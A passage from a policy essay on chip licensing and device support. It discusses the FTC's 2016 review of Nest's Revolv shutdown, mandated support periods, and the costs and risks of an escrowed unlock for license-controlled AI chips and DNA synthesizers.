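A law could require manufacturers or authorities to keep devices working for a set number of years. American buyers had little protection in 2016, as the Revolv case shows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated whether the shutdown was unfair. In *Nest Labs, Inc., FTC File No. 162-3119*, Engle (2016) wrote that FTC staff were concerned that buyers would not expect their hubs to become unusable and could not reasonably avoid the harm. The agency closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was giving full refunds. Engle added that this was not a finding that Nest had obeyed the law. In guidance for other companies, the FTC (2016) warned that serious issues arise when a company unilaterally makes a product stop working, but it did not set a minimum period of support.

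A legal minimum would have helped Revolv's customers, because Nest could afford to comply. It would have done much less for Gigaset's, since an insolvent company may have no money to run servers. The law would have to require the authority to set money aside while still solvent. If a license service cost $5 million a year, five years would cost $25 million, or $25 per chip for a fleet of a million, which is tiny compared with the price of a data center chip. The money would have to be out of reach of the authority's creditors, and somebody would still need the keys to run the service.

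### An unlock held in escrow

The authority could also prepare a final message that makes devices stop requiring licenses, and leave it with an independent escrow agent who would release it only under agreed conditions, such as the authority disappearing. Owners could then use their devices permanently. Bose's last update did something similar for its speakers.

Designers would have to plan for this before making the chips. Petrie's security blocks would reject a license signed years earlier, so the manufacturer would have to build in a second type of message that the blocks accept at any time. A firmware design could use a final update that removes the license check, but the ratchet that keeps out old software versions might reject it, so the authority would have to sign a new unlocking update each time it raised the minimum version.

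An escrowed unlock seriously weakens the license as a safety measure. A universal unlock would work on smuggled and stolen chips as well as legitimate ones, and nobody could take it back once it was public. Thieves would have a reason to store chips they could not yet use. If the escrow agent released the unlock after six months of silence from the authority, someone who wanted unrestricted chips would also have a reason to destroy the authority.

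Suppose the fleet is worth $30 billion and there is a 1 percent chance that the authority will disappear with no successor. The unlock message then saves an average of $300 million. If there is also a 0.5 percent chance that the message will leak early, it is worth having only if a leak would do less than $60 billion of harm, even if a planned release would do none. A leak would do far less harm than that for tractors, but it might do more for chips that could train a dangerous AI model.

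The authority could make the unlock less dangerous by signing a separate unlock message for each device and having the agent destroy the messages for stolen devices. It could also split the messages among several agents, or allow their release only when the chips were too old to be useful for the largest training runs. Old chips might still become dangerous if better algorithms let people do more with them.

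A chip that falls back on a permanent baseline ruleset when its license expires avoids some of these problems, because it needs no final message that someone could steal. Even a very old DNA synthesizer might be able to make a dangerous sequence, so the authority should not prepare a full unlock for one. It could let the machine keep making sequences already on its approved list and set aside money to refund the owner for the lost use.
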